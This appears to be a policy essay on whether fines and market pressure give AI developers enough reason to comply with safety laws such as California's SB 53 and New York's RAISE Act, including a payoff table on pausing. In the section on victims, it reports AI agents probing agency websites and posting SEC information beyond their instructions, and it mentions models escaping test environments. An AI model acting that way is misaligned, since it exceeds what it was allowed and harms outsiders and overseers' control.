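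Illinois passed the first state law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the audits work like Guidehouse's reviews, they will show whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules are adequate.

### Fines of a million dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation in New York and $1 million per violation in California.

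The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million in about 17 hours. A company with revenue of $20 billion does so in less than half an hour, and Meta, which also develops AI models, does so in under three minutes at its 2025 revenue. Even a developer certain to be caught would save money by paying a $1 million fine rather than accepting a costly pause. The hypothetical week of idle chips would cost about 190 times as much as the fine.

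Under the deterrence calculation, fines this small give a developer almost no reason to comply unless complying is cheap. Publishing a framework and reporting an incident are cheap, so the laws may well get companies to do both. The 2022 housing settlement worked with an even smaller penalty, partly because compliance cost Meta little.

The laws are less suited to making a developer slow down. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet its new legal duties. It also keeps an older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's own approach, includes practices that go beyond the law, and may define catastrophic risk differently. Keeping the two separate is reasonable, since a company that could be fined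 for every broken promise would make fewer of them. But a regulator may find it hard to fine OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the older document.

The number of people harmed also doesn't affect how most of these violations are counted. A missed incident report is one violation whether the incident affected ten people or a million, much as the Fair Housing Act allowed one penalty for Meta's housing ads. The European Union's AI Act scales fines with the company's size, up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which would outweigh the cost of that week of idle chips if the chance of such a fine is above about one in three.

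Victims can also sue developers for the harm itself, as the states sued Meta over minors on Instagram, and a court could award far more than any of these fines. Meta's record shows that such suits can lead to large payments, but that the payments come years after the harm began.

### Victims, rivals and very large failures

AI safety rules differ from fairness rules in at least three ways that affect the incentive to comply, one of which is who gets hurt. A woman who never sees a job ad on Facebook doesn't pay for the site, but Facebook loses some revenue if she stops using it. OpenAI's agents could affect Hugging Face, and the US agencies whose websites they probed, whether or not those organisations were OpenAI's customers. In one incident that Condon reports, agents gathered freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet,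 which went beyond their instructions. An organisation that was never a customer can complain or sue, but it can't switch to a competitor.

Rivals probably gain more too. When an employer moves its ads from Facebook to Google, Facebook loses some revenue. A developer that falls behind may lose more. Anthropic and others now use their models to build the next ones, so a delay in one model can delay those that follow. OpenAI argues for shared limits so that careful companies are not left behind.

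Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to pause. Pausing costs a developer $200 million in idle chips but saves it $300 million in expected lawsuits and lost reputation. If only one pauses, $200 million of its business moves to the other. The table shows the result for one developer, in millions of dollars.

| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pauses | +100 | −100 |
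| The developer continues | +200 | 0 |

Both developers do better if both pause than if neither does, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. A promise to pause if the rival pauses is not enough, because each would gain by promising and then quietly continuing. They need someone who can check that they have paused and a penalty of more than $100 million for cheating, and the proposal from Altman and Brockman includes neither.

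A developer could protect itself from losing business by adding a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax a safeguard once a rival releases a similar model without that safeguard. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Under Meta's settlement over minors, by contrast, the limits on teenagers become stricter if TikTok, Snap and YouTube accept similar ones. AI developers could make a similar agreement, in which each company's limits tighten as more companies join.

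The most important difference between ad fairness rules and AI safety rules may be how much harm a single failure can do. Under the final targets for VRS, about one in twelve large housing ads are allowed to miss the limit for sex. A regulator can tolerate that because one skewed ad does limited harm, but a rule that let one in twelve dangerous models escape from its test environment would be unacceptable. Researchers also learned a good deal about VRS by buying 72 cheap ads, whereas regulators can't cause catastrophes in order to study them.

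Penalties after the fact also work badly for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million, so it has reason to spend at most a tenth of what prevention is worth to everybody else. A larger fine wouldn't help, since the company would already be bankrupt. For harms of this size, rules have to work beforehand, by requiring safeguards or stopping a training run. This limit on what penalties can do is a stronger argument for outside assessors and limits than the advertising evidence.

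### Whether the market already rewards safety

Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in three months, although no state law seems to have required this. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reaches the framework's Critical level of capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of such concerns.

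Developers also compete to look safe. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down and supported this with a 186-page report on its risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for stock market listings at the time. Investors and insurers who might have to pay for a disaster have good reason to ask about safeguards.

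This is evidence that a company will accept a costly safeguard without the threat of a large fine. But it's hard to say why OpenAI did so. Both pauses followed incidents that affected outsiders, and lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI probably acted out of some mixture of concern about safety, its reputation and tougher laws. If reputation was the main reason, it seems to have motivated OpenAI only after something had gone wrong.

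Customers can easily notice some drawbacks of safety measures, such as a refused question or a late release, but not whether a developer's test environment is secure. Nobody appears to have published data showing that customers pay more for a model with stronger safeguards, or that insurers charge its developer less. Business customers are the most likely to pay more. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems has good reason to ask whether the agent gets around restrictions, and a developer that wants the bank's business has to answer. Safeguards that satisfy the bank may also protect outsiders.

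The more a safety measure costs a developer, the more the market has to reward it. Classifiers that add less than 1% to a developer's computing costs need only a small reward, and a few careful business customers may be enough to provide it. Delaying the largest training run for months would take a much larger reward, and the benefit would go mainly to people who buy nothing from the company.
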